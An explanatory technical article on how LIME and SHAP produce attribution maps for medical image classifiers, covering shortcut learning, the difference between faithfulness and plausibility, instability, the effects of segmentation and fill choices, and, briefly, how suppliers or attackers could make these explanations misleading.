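# LIME and SHAP in medical imaging: what their explanations show and how they can be manipulated

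## Medical image classifiers and explanations made after training

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. In medical imaging, researchers apply them to classifiers, programs that take in a scan or photograph and return a score for a disease. Both methods divide the image into regions and estimate how much each region contributed to the score. The result is usually a coloured overlay that a doctor or engineer can compare with the original image. The overlay sometimes misrepresents the reasons for the classifier's score, and a person with access to the right part of the system can make it misleading on purpose.

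### From an X-ray to a probability

CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from Stanford University, is a convenient example because its design is simple. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) shrank each frontal chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through a 121-layer convolutional neural network. Such a network slides small filters over the image, then more filters over the results, so that later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer adds up these responses with learned weights and converts the total to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, the network's output for "pneumonia".

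The training material was ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels that a program had extracted from the radiology reports. For an image with label $y$ (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise), training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L = -w_+\, y\log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $w_+$ is the share of negative images in the training set and $w_-$ the share of positive ones. The weights keep the many negative films from swamping the few positive ones. They also mean that $p$ is not a patient's actual chance of having pneumonia: it tends to run higher, since the loss treats the two classes as if they were equally common.

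The formula has no term for location, so the training doesn't indicate where on the film the pneumonia is, or even that the lungs matter. Any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the loss.

### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually report a classifier's performance as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The ROC curve plots the share of diseased patients the classifier flags against the share of healthy patients it flags, for every possible cut-off on its output. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher output than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. CheXNet reached 0.768 for pneumonia, the best published figure on that dataset at the time.

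Now suppose that a dataset comes in equal parts from two hospitals. At the first, which treats sicker patients, 60% of the films show pneumonia; at the second, 10% do. The first hospital also puts a metal marker in the corner of its films. A classifier that responds to the marker and to nothing else would give a high output to 86% of the pneumonia cases and to 31% of the others, which works out at an AUROC of 0.77. That is CheXNet's figure, from a program that ignores the lungs. (The numbers are invented, and they are no evidence that CheXNet worked this way.)

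Testing on more films from the same two hospitals would not expose the problem, because the marker predicts the label there too. Rajpurkar and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and the test images, which guards against a network that has memorised patients. But they drew both sets from the same collection, so their test would not expose a network that relies on a pattern found throughout that collection.

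The marker in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. At a third hospital without markers, the imaginary classifier's AUROC would drop to 0.5.

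### Explanations computed afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is meant to show what a trained model's output depended on, and is computed without changing the model. The alternative is a model designed so that people can follow it, such as a short decision tree. For images, the usual post-hoc explanation is an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map), a picture that gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to a prediction.

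LIME and SHAP can work from the classifier's outputs alone, so the literature calls them model-agnostic, though some versions of SHAP use the network's internals. Both make masked copies of an image, replacing some regions with a fill value such as black or grey, and record how the output changes. LIME fits a simple model to those changes, while SHAP averages the difference each region makes across many combinations of the other regions.

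A chest film with a grey patch over half of one lung is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it is unlike the images the classifier was trained on and those it will be used on. Training does little to constrain the classifier's output for such an image. LIME and SHAP therefore infer what matters on real films partly from the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic ones.

Gradient-based maps take the other route and use the network's internal derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal value or a pixel changes slightly. One of them, Grad-CAM, builds on an older method, the class activation map, which CheXNet's developers used for their own pictures. A class activation map takes the feature maps $f_k$ from the last convolutional layer (each a coarse grid that records where one learned pattern occurs) and adds them up, using the weights $w_{c,k}$ that connect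 them to disease $c$: $M_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} f_k$. Grad-CAM extends the idea to many more network designs by replacing those weights with the average gradient of the disease score over each feature map, and it keeps only the positive part of the sum. Integrated Gradients compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, and credits pixel $i$ with

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

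the pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient as the baseline turns gradually into the image.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, were writing about language processing, but the distinction they press applies to images just as well. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in medicine mostly means how well it matches what an expert would point to. A map can have either property without the other. Take a film with a visible lesion:

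| | The map highlights the lesion | The map does not highlight the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the lesion** | Plausible, and faithful on this point | Implausible and unfaithful: a reader may reject a sound prediction |
| **The model does not use the lesion** | Plausible but unfaithful: a reader may accept a prediction that rests on something else | Implausible, and faithful if the map highlights what the model did use |

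A person looking at the map can tell which column of the table applies but not which row, which is what they wanted to know. The condition in the bottom right cell also matters, because a map that assigns credit at random will miss the lesion too, without being faithful to the model.

One of CheXNet's published examples shows how hard it can be to tell which feature a network used. The patient has a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and the radiologist who wrote the caption credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung. But chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the network could also have predicted the label from the tube. A coarse map highlighting that side of the chest would be consistent with either explanation.

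People read explanation maps for different purposes. A developer wants to find out whether the model will fail elsewhere, so a map that looks odd but is faithful is useful because it exposes a shortcut before the product ships. A clinician wants to know whether to believe the model's output for one patient. An auditor working for a hospital or a regulator wants to know whether the model relies on anything unacceptable across many patients, and may have to trust much of what the supplier says, so the supplier's motives matter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of whoever does the explaining rather than as a virtue of the explanation, and counts justification and persuasion among the uses of explanations.

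Plausible but unfaithful explanations (the bottom left cell) are the dangerous ones for clinicians and auditors. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts cannot tell whether a map is faithful to the model by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human judgement of a map measures its plausibility. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, reports that the maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. But Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content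 words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system, even though none of its highlights would show how the model reached its decision.

They do not conclude that explanations are worthless. An explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and a single counterexample does not show how often a method misleads. They would prefer that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

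### Measuring the maps

The most direct test of faithfulness is erasure. The tester removes the regions that the map ranks highest and checks whether the model's output falls, or removes the lowest-ranked regions and checks that the output barely changes. But an erased image is again out of distribution, so the output may fall because the erasure made the image unfamiliar to the model, not because it removed evidence.

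Many studies instead compare the map with an expert's outline of the disease. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the map highlights and $B$ the set inside the outline, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

A highlighted area of 1,500 pixels that shares 500 with an expert's outline of 1,000 has an intersection over union (IoU) of 500/2,000, or 0.25. Most maps give pixels continuous values, so someone has to choose a cut-off for "highlighted", and a different cut-off gives a different IoU. Whatever the cut-off, agreement with an expert's outline measures plausibility.

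The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two pictures with each other. For matching small patches $a$ and $b$ it is the product of two fractions,

$$\frac{2m_a m_b+k}{m_a^2+m_b^2+k}\;\times\;\frac{2v_{ab}+k'}{v_a+v_b+k'}.$$

The first fraction compares the patches' mean brightness, $m_a$ and $m_b$. The second compares their patterns of light and dark, using the variance of each patch ($v_a$ and $v_b$) and the covariance of the two ($v_{ab}$). The small constants $k$ and $k'$ prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for pictures with no structure in common. In studies of manipulation, a low SSIM between the maps from before and after an intervention means that the explanation has changed a great deal. A high SSIM between an original scan and an altered one suggests that the alteration is hard to see.

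### How widely researchers use these methods

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Post-hoc methods were the main approach in 305 of them. Of those, 163 used visualisations, most often Grad-CAM and its relatives, and 111 used methods that score the relevance of features, mostly SHAP. LIME appeared only three times in the second group.

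These figures do not describe medical imaging as a whole, because the review included only studies that focused on explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an explanation method of any kind in only 40 of 213 studies. A study counted under SHAP also may not have produced a SHAP map. Fotopoulos and colleagues found SHAP in 50 of 139 studies of CT scans, ahead of Grad-CAM with 29. But such methods often score clinical data or radiomic features (numerical measurements of a tumour's shape and texture), and the output is then a ranked list. In dentistry, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) found Grad-CAM in 36 of 61 studies, SHAP in six and LIME in two.

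Only about half of the cancer-imaging studies (193) reported validating their explanations in any way. The most common method, used in 104 studies, was to ask experts or users for their opinion. Such opinions are evidence of plausibility, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. Ten studies relied on quantitative metrics, but most of those metrics rated the model's predictions rather than the explanations. A typical example is a kidney study described in *Explainable AI in healthcare*. Its developers ran LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on a classifier for 12,446 CT images and suggested that the explanations could improve acceptance by clinicians, but they reported no quantitative test of whether the explanations were faithful or stable.

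### Where an attacker could intervene

Someone who wants a misleading map can work on the model, on the background data or on the image.

Control of the model lies mainly with its supplier, who can retrain the network or wrap other code around it. A supplier who wanted to manipulate the explanations would aim for a classifier that keeps its predictions on real films while LIME or SHAP returns an innocent-looking map. Such a classifier would violate an assumption that, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, researchers often make when they test faithfulness: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

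Background data are the reference examples against which SHAP measures a feature's contribution. Whoever chooses them decides what the patient's image is compared with, and can do so without changing the network. An auditor who accepts the supplier's background data leaves that choice to the supplier. LIME does not use background data in this sense, but the fill value it substitutes for hidden parts of the image sets up a similar comparison.

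Images are stored, transferred and preprocessed between the scanner and the classifier. An attacker with access to any of these steps could alter the pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice, changing the explanation map but not the prediction. This doesn't require changing the model's weights or the reference data, but working out which pixels to alter usually takes some knowledge of the model or many queries to it.

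## How LIME explains an image

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which describes how a network's output changes across variations of one image, rather than describing the whole network. The description is a formula short enough for a person to read, consisting of a constant plus one number for each region of the image.

### The procedure

For an image, the program works through six steps.

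1. A segmentation algorithm divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring, similar pixels. There are usually a few dozen.
2. The program makes many masked images, each with a random subset of superpixels replaced by a fill value (grey, in the original paper).
3. It runs the classifier on every masked image and records the score for the class of interest.
4. It gives each masked image a weight, which is larger the closer that image is to the original.
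5. It fits a surrogate model, a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions are present.
6. It displays the regions with the largest positive coefficients.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to solving

$$\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the original image. Each $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros, one per region, where 1 keeps the region and 0 replaces it with the fill value; $z$ is the resulting masked image, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for it. The surrogate $g$ comes from the family $G$ of linear formulas $g(z')=w\cdot z'$, so $w_j$ is the coefficient of region $j$. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between images and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A small width gives distant masks little weight. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it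 to infinity for any formula with more than $K$ non-zero coefficients, which limits the explanation to $K$ regions. Finding the best $K$ regions exactly is impractical, so they choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the chosen regions by least squares. Their image examples use $K=10$.

The default software differs from the paper. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the program segments the image with an algorithm called quickshift, makes 1,000 masks, and fills each hidden region with that region's own average colour. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly, instead of a hard limit on the number of regions. Users typically display the top five coefficients.

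It also decides whether to keep each region by a fair coin toss. The 2016 algorithm first picked at random how many regions to keep, so some masks left the image almost complete. With coin tosses on 50 regions, a mask typically removes about 25, and the chance that it keeps 45 or more is about two in a billion. The surrogate is therefore fitted almost entirely to images that are about half blank. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured how far LIME's masked images lie from the originals on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The distance was about 0.7 on a scale where an all-black image would be at 1, so the masked images are not very local to the original.

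The weights do not correct for this very much. Garreau and Mardaoui give the default weight of a mask that hides a share $t$ of the regions as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25,$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. A mask that hides half of the regions still has a weight of 0.50.

### A film with three regions

The hospital marker from the previous section makes a convenient example. Suppose that a chest film has only three regions: a lung opacity $L$ (a white patch that may be pneumonia), the corner marker $M$, and the rest of the film $B$. Each letter is 1 when the region stays and 0 when the fill value replaces it. An invented classifier gives the pneumonia score

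$$f = 0.10+0.1L+0.5M+0.2LM.$$

The opacity alone adds 0.1, the marker alone adds 0.5, and having both adds a further 0.2. Three regions allow only eight masks, so LIME can test all of them.

| L | M | B | Classifier's score | Linear fit, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
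| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If all eight masks count equally, least squares gives the marker a coefficient of 0.60, the opacity 0.20 and the rest of the film 0, with an intercept of 0.05. The marker's 0.60 is the average score with the marker present (0.75) minus the average without it (0.15). For the full film the formula predicts 0.85, while the classifier's score is 0.90. The gap arises because a linear formula has no term for the extra 0.2 that the opacity and the marker produce only in combination. It adds half of that amount to each coefficient and is then off by 0.05 on every row. (Shapley values, which SHAP uses, also come to 0.60, 0.20 and 0 for this film.)

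Real LIME gives masks different weights, and the coefficients depend on those weights. The next table uses the same eight masks with no ridge penalty.

| Weighting | L | M | B | Prediction for the full film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Default width, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Extremely narrow | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |

No single row is correct, because the kernel width determines what the marker's coefficient measures. With an extremely narrow kernel, it is the drop in score when the marker is removed from the complete film. With equal weights, it is the marker's average effect across films with various other parts missing. Without the kernel width, readers cannot tell which of these a LIME map shows.

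The number of regions displayed also affects what the user sees. A map that shows only the region with the highest weight highlights the marker. If the map shows the top two regions in the same green, a radiologist also sees the opacity highlighted, which looks reassuring, but can't tell that the marker received about three times as much credit. Some published maps have this problem. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* divided each photograph into 50 regions, made 2,000 masks and coloured influential regions green, with a minimum weight of 0.01, so regions with weights of 0.02 and 0.60 would look alike.

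A linear formula fits the invented classifier fairly well, accounting for 98% of the variation in its eight scores. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend giving users an estimate of this kind, because a classifier that is strongly non-linear near the image may have no faithful linear explanation. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet, at the default width, the surrogate accounted for almost none of the variation it was supposed to explain. The original evidence for LIME's faithfulness came from book and DVD reviews, not images. In those tests, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two deliberately simple classifiers used.

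LIME also cannot express some properties of an image, however the regions are chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where the sepia tone is not confined to any single patch. Similarly, if one hospital's chest films are slightly darker overall and the classifier relies on that difference, hiding regions will not isolate it.

### How the regions are cut

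Garreau and Mardaoui proved several results about LIME on images using classifiers simple enough to analyse, including a shape detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all the others 0. If the segmentation splits the shape among $p$ superpixels, then with a wide kernel and black fill each of them gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, because keeping one piece changes the output only in masks that also keep all the others.

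If the shape is split into two pieces, each gets 0.5. If it is split into four, each gets 0.125, so the total falls from 1 to 0.5. The relative sizes of the pieces don't matter, so even a sliver of the shape crossing into a second region halves the credit of the region that holds the rest. A nodule could therefore look unimportant on a LIME map because of where the segmentation algorithm placed a boundary.

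In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2019) used LIME to explain two publicly available networks that detect tumour tissue in small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels and is labelled positive if the central 32-by-32 square contains any tumour. They compared three segmentation algorithms: SLIC, quickshift and Felzenszwalb's graph-based method. To keep the comparison fair, they used only patches that all three could divide into the same number of regions, typically 20 to 40. They filled the hidden regions with black.

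The three methods usually agreed roughly on where the important tissue was, though SLIC tended to give it the lowest coefficients. They disagreed where tumour of uniform texture covered the whole patch. No single region mattered there, because its neighbours contained the same evidence, so the map was nearly white. But Felzenszwalb's method sometimes merged all the similar tissue into one large region, which then received a coefficient above 0.95, even though the network and the patch were the same. When the researchers cut patches into hundreds of regions, the coefficients fell almost to zero.

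They also tried a method that divides the patch into grids of 9, 16, 36, 64, 144, 256 and 576 squares, runs LIME on each grid and adds up the seven maps. The combined map was coarser but usually highlighted the same areas, and the method has no segmentation settings to tune.

Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the highlighted areas generally fell inside the pathologists' outlines. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in six of the ten patches they illustrate, the outline covered all or nearly all of the image, so a highlight could hardly fall outside it. For one of these six, the network was over 98% confident that the patch contained tumour, yet the map was almost blank on the usual colour scale of −1 to 1. The researchers redrew it on several other scales, the narrowest running from −0.001 to 0.001 and the widest from −0.8 to 0.8, and suggest that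 varying the scale can help to bring out relevant regions. They also found that coefficients changed by 0.0001 to 0.001 just from running LIME again, so some of the colour at the narrowest setting could be noise.

Automatic segmentation has trouble with blurred edges and noise, which are common in medical images. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that LIME favours sharp boundaries between superpixels, and that noise changes the sizes of the superpixels and therefore the areas LIME marks as relevant. The LIMEcraft tool lets the user outline a skin lesion by hand before LIME runs. This keeps the lesion in one piece, but it also builds the user's idea of what matters into the explanation.

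### What replaces a hidden region

For a classifier that simply adds up pixel values $x_u$ with fixed weights $\lambda_u$, Garreau and Mardaoui derived LIME's coefficient exactly. For region $J_j$ it is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(x_u-\bar x_u),$$

where $\bar x_u$ is the fill value at pixel $u$. A region gets no credit if the fill matches what was already there, however much the classifier relies on it.

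The default fill replaces each region with its own average colour, but segmentation algorithms look for regions that are already uniform in colour, so the fill may change little. If a classifier responds to the brightness of a lung opacity and weights all the opacity's pixels equally, the differences from the average cancel out and the opacity's coefficient is exactly zero. Black fill would give the opacity a large coefficient, but it changes little in areas that are already dark, such as the area of air that a collapsed lung leaves on the film.

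The same formula connects LIME with Integrated Gradients. Real networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them linearly, using the average gradient between the image and its filled-in version. Under this approximation, LIME's coefficient for a region should be close to the sum of the Integrated Gradients over its pixels. They tested this on 1,000 photographs and three large networks, comparing the top five regions from each method by the Jaccard index, the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. The index was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 for random picks. The methods are therefore related, but they often highlight different regions of the same image.

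Trying other simple fills does not always help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME on a photograph of a band-aid with eight fill colours, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring regions. None made the band-aid the most important region. Colour is only part of the difficulty, because the network can still recognise a band-aid from a flat patch with the same outline.

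A generative model can instead fill the masked regions with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) did this with a variant called LIME-G, which Lindl and colleagues updated with a newer model, LaMa. They compared masked and real images by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the distribution of a network's internal features differs between two sets of images (lower means more alike). The LaMa version scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so by this measure the older generator's images were less realistic than ordinary LIME's patches of flat colour.

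A generator that fills hidden regions more realistically can also restore the object it was meant to remove. When LaMa filled a region containing rose hips, it used the red edges left outside the region to paint the rose hips back in, and the developers had to enlarge the hidden area to prevent this. A generator could likewise restore an opacity on a chest X-ray from its blurred margin. LaMa was trained on photographs of places and faces, and Lindl and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, so their results give little idea of how well the approach would work on X-rays.

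Unrealistic masked images also leave room for manipulation, since a program that can recognise them can treat them differently from real films.

### Why two runs give different maps

With 50 regions there are about $10^{15}$ possible masks, and LIME tries perhaps a thousand. The three-region film shows how much the coefficients can depend on which masks are drawn. Suppose LIME tries only four masks: the full film and the three that keep a single region. The linear formula then gives the marker a coefficient of 0.60, the opacity 0.20 and the rest of the film 0.10, although the classifier ignores the rest of the film. If another run draws the full film and the three masks that hide a single region, the coefficients are 0.70, 0.30 and 0. The formula fits its four masks perfectly in both cases, so measuring the fit would not reveal the problem.

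Garreau and Mardaoui proved that this variation shrinks towards zero as the number of masks grows, and that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the image and the settings. Their proof guarantees this only for impractically large numbers of masks, because the required number contains the factor $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$ for $d$ regions, and at the default width $\nu$ the exponential alone is about $6\times10^{27}$. Far fewer are enough in practice, but the number has to be found by experiment. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues repeated explanations until the coefficients were stable, and settled on 10,000 masks. The largest coefficients were then typically between 0.5 and 0.9, so differences of 0.001 or less did not matter in their study.

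Tan and colleagues found LIME unstable on ImageNet when they ran it with ten random seeds per image and compared the top 20 regions. At the default width and with over 2,000 masks, the Jaccard index was about 0.4, which means that two runs shared only about 11 of their 20 regions. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights, but switching the weights off made the maps more stable.

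Tan and colleagues attribute the instability to those weights. They give a mask that hides $k$ regions a weight of $e^{-16k}$, which is about $10^{-70}$ when ten of 20 regions are hidden. Nearly all the masked images then have almost no effect on the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero, and their order is largely accidental. Garreau and Mardaoui give the same mask a weight of 0.50, so the two papers cannot be describing the same default. The figure of 0.4 may hold only for Tan and colleagues' steeper weighting.

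Several remedies change how the program draws its masks. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a statistical test to decide whether it has drawn enough. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) addresses maps whose coefficients are all small and nearly equal. It replaces purely random draws with stratified ones, which deliberately spread the masks over different types. GLIME, Tan and colleagues' method, draws masks close to the original image and produced stable maps with 200 to 400 masks.

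Stability does not show that an explanation is accurate, however. At the default kernel width, the formula for one version of GLIME keeps each region with a probability of 0.9999999. Almost all of several hundred masks would then leave the image untouched, and the runs would agree because they contained no information about any region. Wider kernels avoid this problem. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it does not make the map more accurate.

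### Stability on medical images

There is little recent medical evidence. *MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) reports 100% stability on chest X-rays. Instead of drawing masked images at random, its method links the regions in a graph, switches them off systematically and keeps or discards each masked image according to how confident the classifier is about it. Identical inputs therefore always give identical maps, and the 100% confirms that the program works as designed. The paper also reports that the highlighted areas were closer to the annotated abnormalities than LIME's were, which makes the maps more plausible.

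*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, says that standard LIME often gives unstable explanations and that its masked tissue is too unrealistic to support much biological interpretation. It describes two stabilised variants, SLICE and BayLIME, as more reproducible but still used only in research. It recommends running LIME repeatedly on the same image and reporting the rank correlation between the runs. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a team that ran LIME 20 times per case, but on a model that used patients' medical histories rather than scans.

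*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a drop of up to 53% in the stability of explanations after 10% noise is added to medical images. That figure is for post-hoc explanations in general, not LIME in particular. It also concerns a change to the image, whereas LIME's maps can differ between two runs on the same image.

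## How SHAP divides a prediction among image regions

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that someone must choose. SHAP removes that choice by defining each feature's contribution as its Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) pointed out that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a constant plus one number per feature, and argued that Shapley values are the right numbers to use.

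### Putting the regions back one at a time

Start from a film on which every region is hidden, put the regions back one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. The change that a region makes depends on what is already visible, so the calculation runs through every possible order and takes the average. That average is the region's Shapley value. For region $i$ out of $d$ regions,

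$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the classifier's score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in $S$ become visible before $i$ does.

On the three-region film from the previous section, the marker $M$ raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60 if it is restored before the lung opacity $L$, and from 0.20 to 0.90 if it is restored after. Each case covers half of the six orders, so the marker's credit is the average of 0.50 and 0.70, which is 0.60. The opacity adds 0.10 before the marker and 0.30 after it, so its credit is 0.20. The rest of the film, $B$, never changes the score and gets 0. The three credits add up to 0.80, the difference between the full film's 0.90 and the blank film's 0.10.

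LIME with equal weights gave the same three coefficients, but its regression also fitted the constant, which left its formula off by 0.05 on every mask. SHAP sets the constant to the blank film's score, so its formula is exact for the full film and the blank one but off by 0.10 on four of the six masks in between. An exact sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the formula describes the classifier well.

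LIME's coefficients match the Shapley values here only because this classifier never depends on a combination of more than two regions. When the segmentation cuts a detector's target shape into four pieces, LIME's total credit can fall to 0.5, while the Shapley values are 0.25 for each piece and still add up to 1. With both methods, the region containing most of the shape loses half its credit if a sliver of the shape falls in a second region.

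Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference between the full film's score and the blank film's score.
- Two regions that always make the same difference get the same credit (symmetry).
- A region that never makes a difference gets nothing (the dummy axiom).
- If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each region's credit is the sum of its credits under the two models (additivity).

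Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a slightly different list of conditions. One of them, which they call consistency, requires that a region's credit not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible. Both proofs take $v$ as given. None of the conditions specifies how to hide a region, although that choice matters a great deal.

### Four ways to avoid the full calculation

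The formula requires the classifier's score for every subset of regions, or $2^d$ scores for $d$ regions. With 50 regions, a computer that could classify a million films a second would take about 36 years to compute one explanation.

KernelSHAP estimates the values by running LIME's regression with different weights and no penalty for complexity. A mask $z'$ that keeps $|z'|$ of the $d$ regions has the weight

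$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the full film and the blank one, so the formula must match both scores exactly. With 50 regions, a mask that keeps or hides a single region has a weight of 0.02, and a mask that hides half of them has a weight of about $6\times10^{-16}$. If a program drew masks in proportion to these weights, about 23% of them would keep or hide just one region, even though vastly more of the possible masks hide half the regions. LIME's coin tosses almost never produce masks that keep or hide just one region.

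On two decision trees, Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than earlier sampling methods to get close to the true Shapley values, and that LIME's values could differ considerably from the true ones. KernelSHAP still estimates Shapley values from random masks, so two runs can give different results. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 masks for small images of handwritten digits.

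Partition SHAP, the version that the shap software package offers for images, uses rectangles instead of superpixels. It cuts the image into two rectangles, divides the credit between them, then repeats the process within each rectangle. The result is an Owen value, a restricted Shapley value that averages only over orders that keep the parts of a rectangle together. The program uses its evaluations on the rectangles where the score changes most and spreads credit evenly within those it leaves uncut, so a map made with few evaluations looks blocky.

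KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP also use the network's internals, and produce a value for every pixel with much less computation. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the values inside the network with those for a reference input. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for the network's small components, where this is easy, and passes them back layer by layer with a version of the chain rule. Lundberg and Lee present the result as an approximation for the whole network, because the method treats the pixels as independent and chains the components together as if they were linear. Gradient SHAP is Integrated Gradients with many baselines. It repeatedly picks an image from the background data and a random point on the way from that image to the patient's, multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the two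 images, and averages the results.

An auditor who can only send films to a supplier's server is limited to KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP.

### What "removing" a region means

A network cannot process a film with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional average,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,],$$

the classifier's mean score over all films that match this patient's in the visible regions. No archive holds enough films with an identical left lung for anyone to compute this directly, so they simplify it twice. If the regions are independent of each other, the program can fill the gap with the same area from other patients' films, whether or not it fits. This is marginal replacement. If the network is also linear, a single fill will do, namely the average of the background films. A plain black fill corresponds to background data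 that consist of one black image.

Conditional and marginal replacement can give conflicting impressions of the same classifier. Suppose that half the films in an archive have both a lung opacity and a corner marker, and the other half have neither. A classifier scores films with the marker 0.90 and films without it 0.10, ignoring the lungs. For a film with both features, conditional replacement gives an average score of 0.50 when both regions are hidden. Revealing either region implies that the other feature is present, so the score rises to 0.90 and revealing the second region adds nothing. The marker and opacity therefore get 0.20 each, and the map gives the lung half of the credit even though the classifier ignores it. With marginal replacement, the marker gets 0.40 and the opacity gets nothing, which is what most people would want to know about this classifier. But this calculation relies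 on films with an opacity and no marker, which do not occur in the archive.

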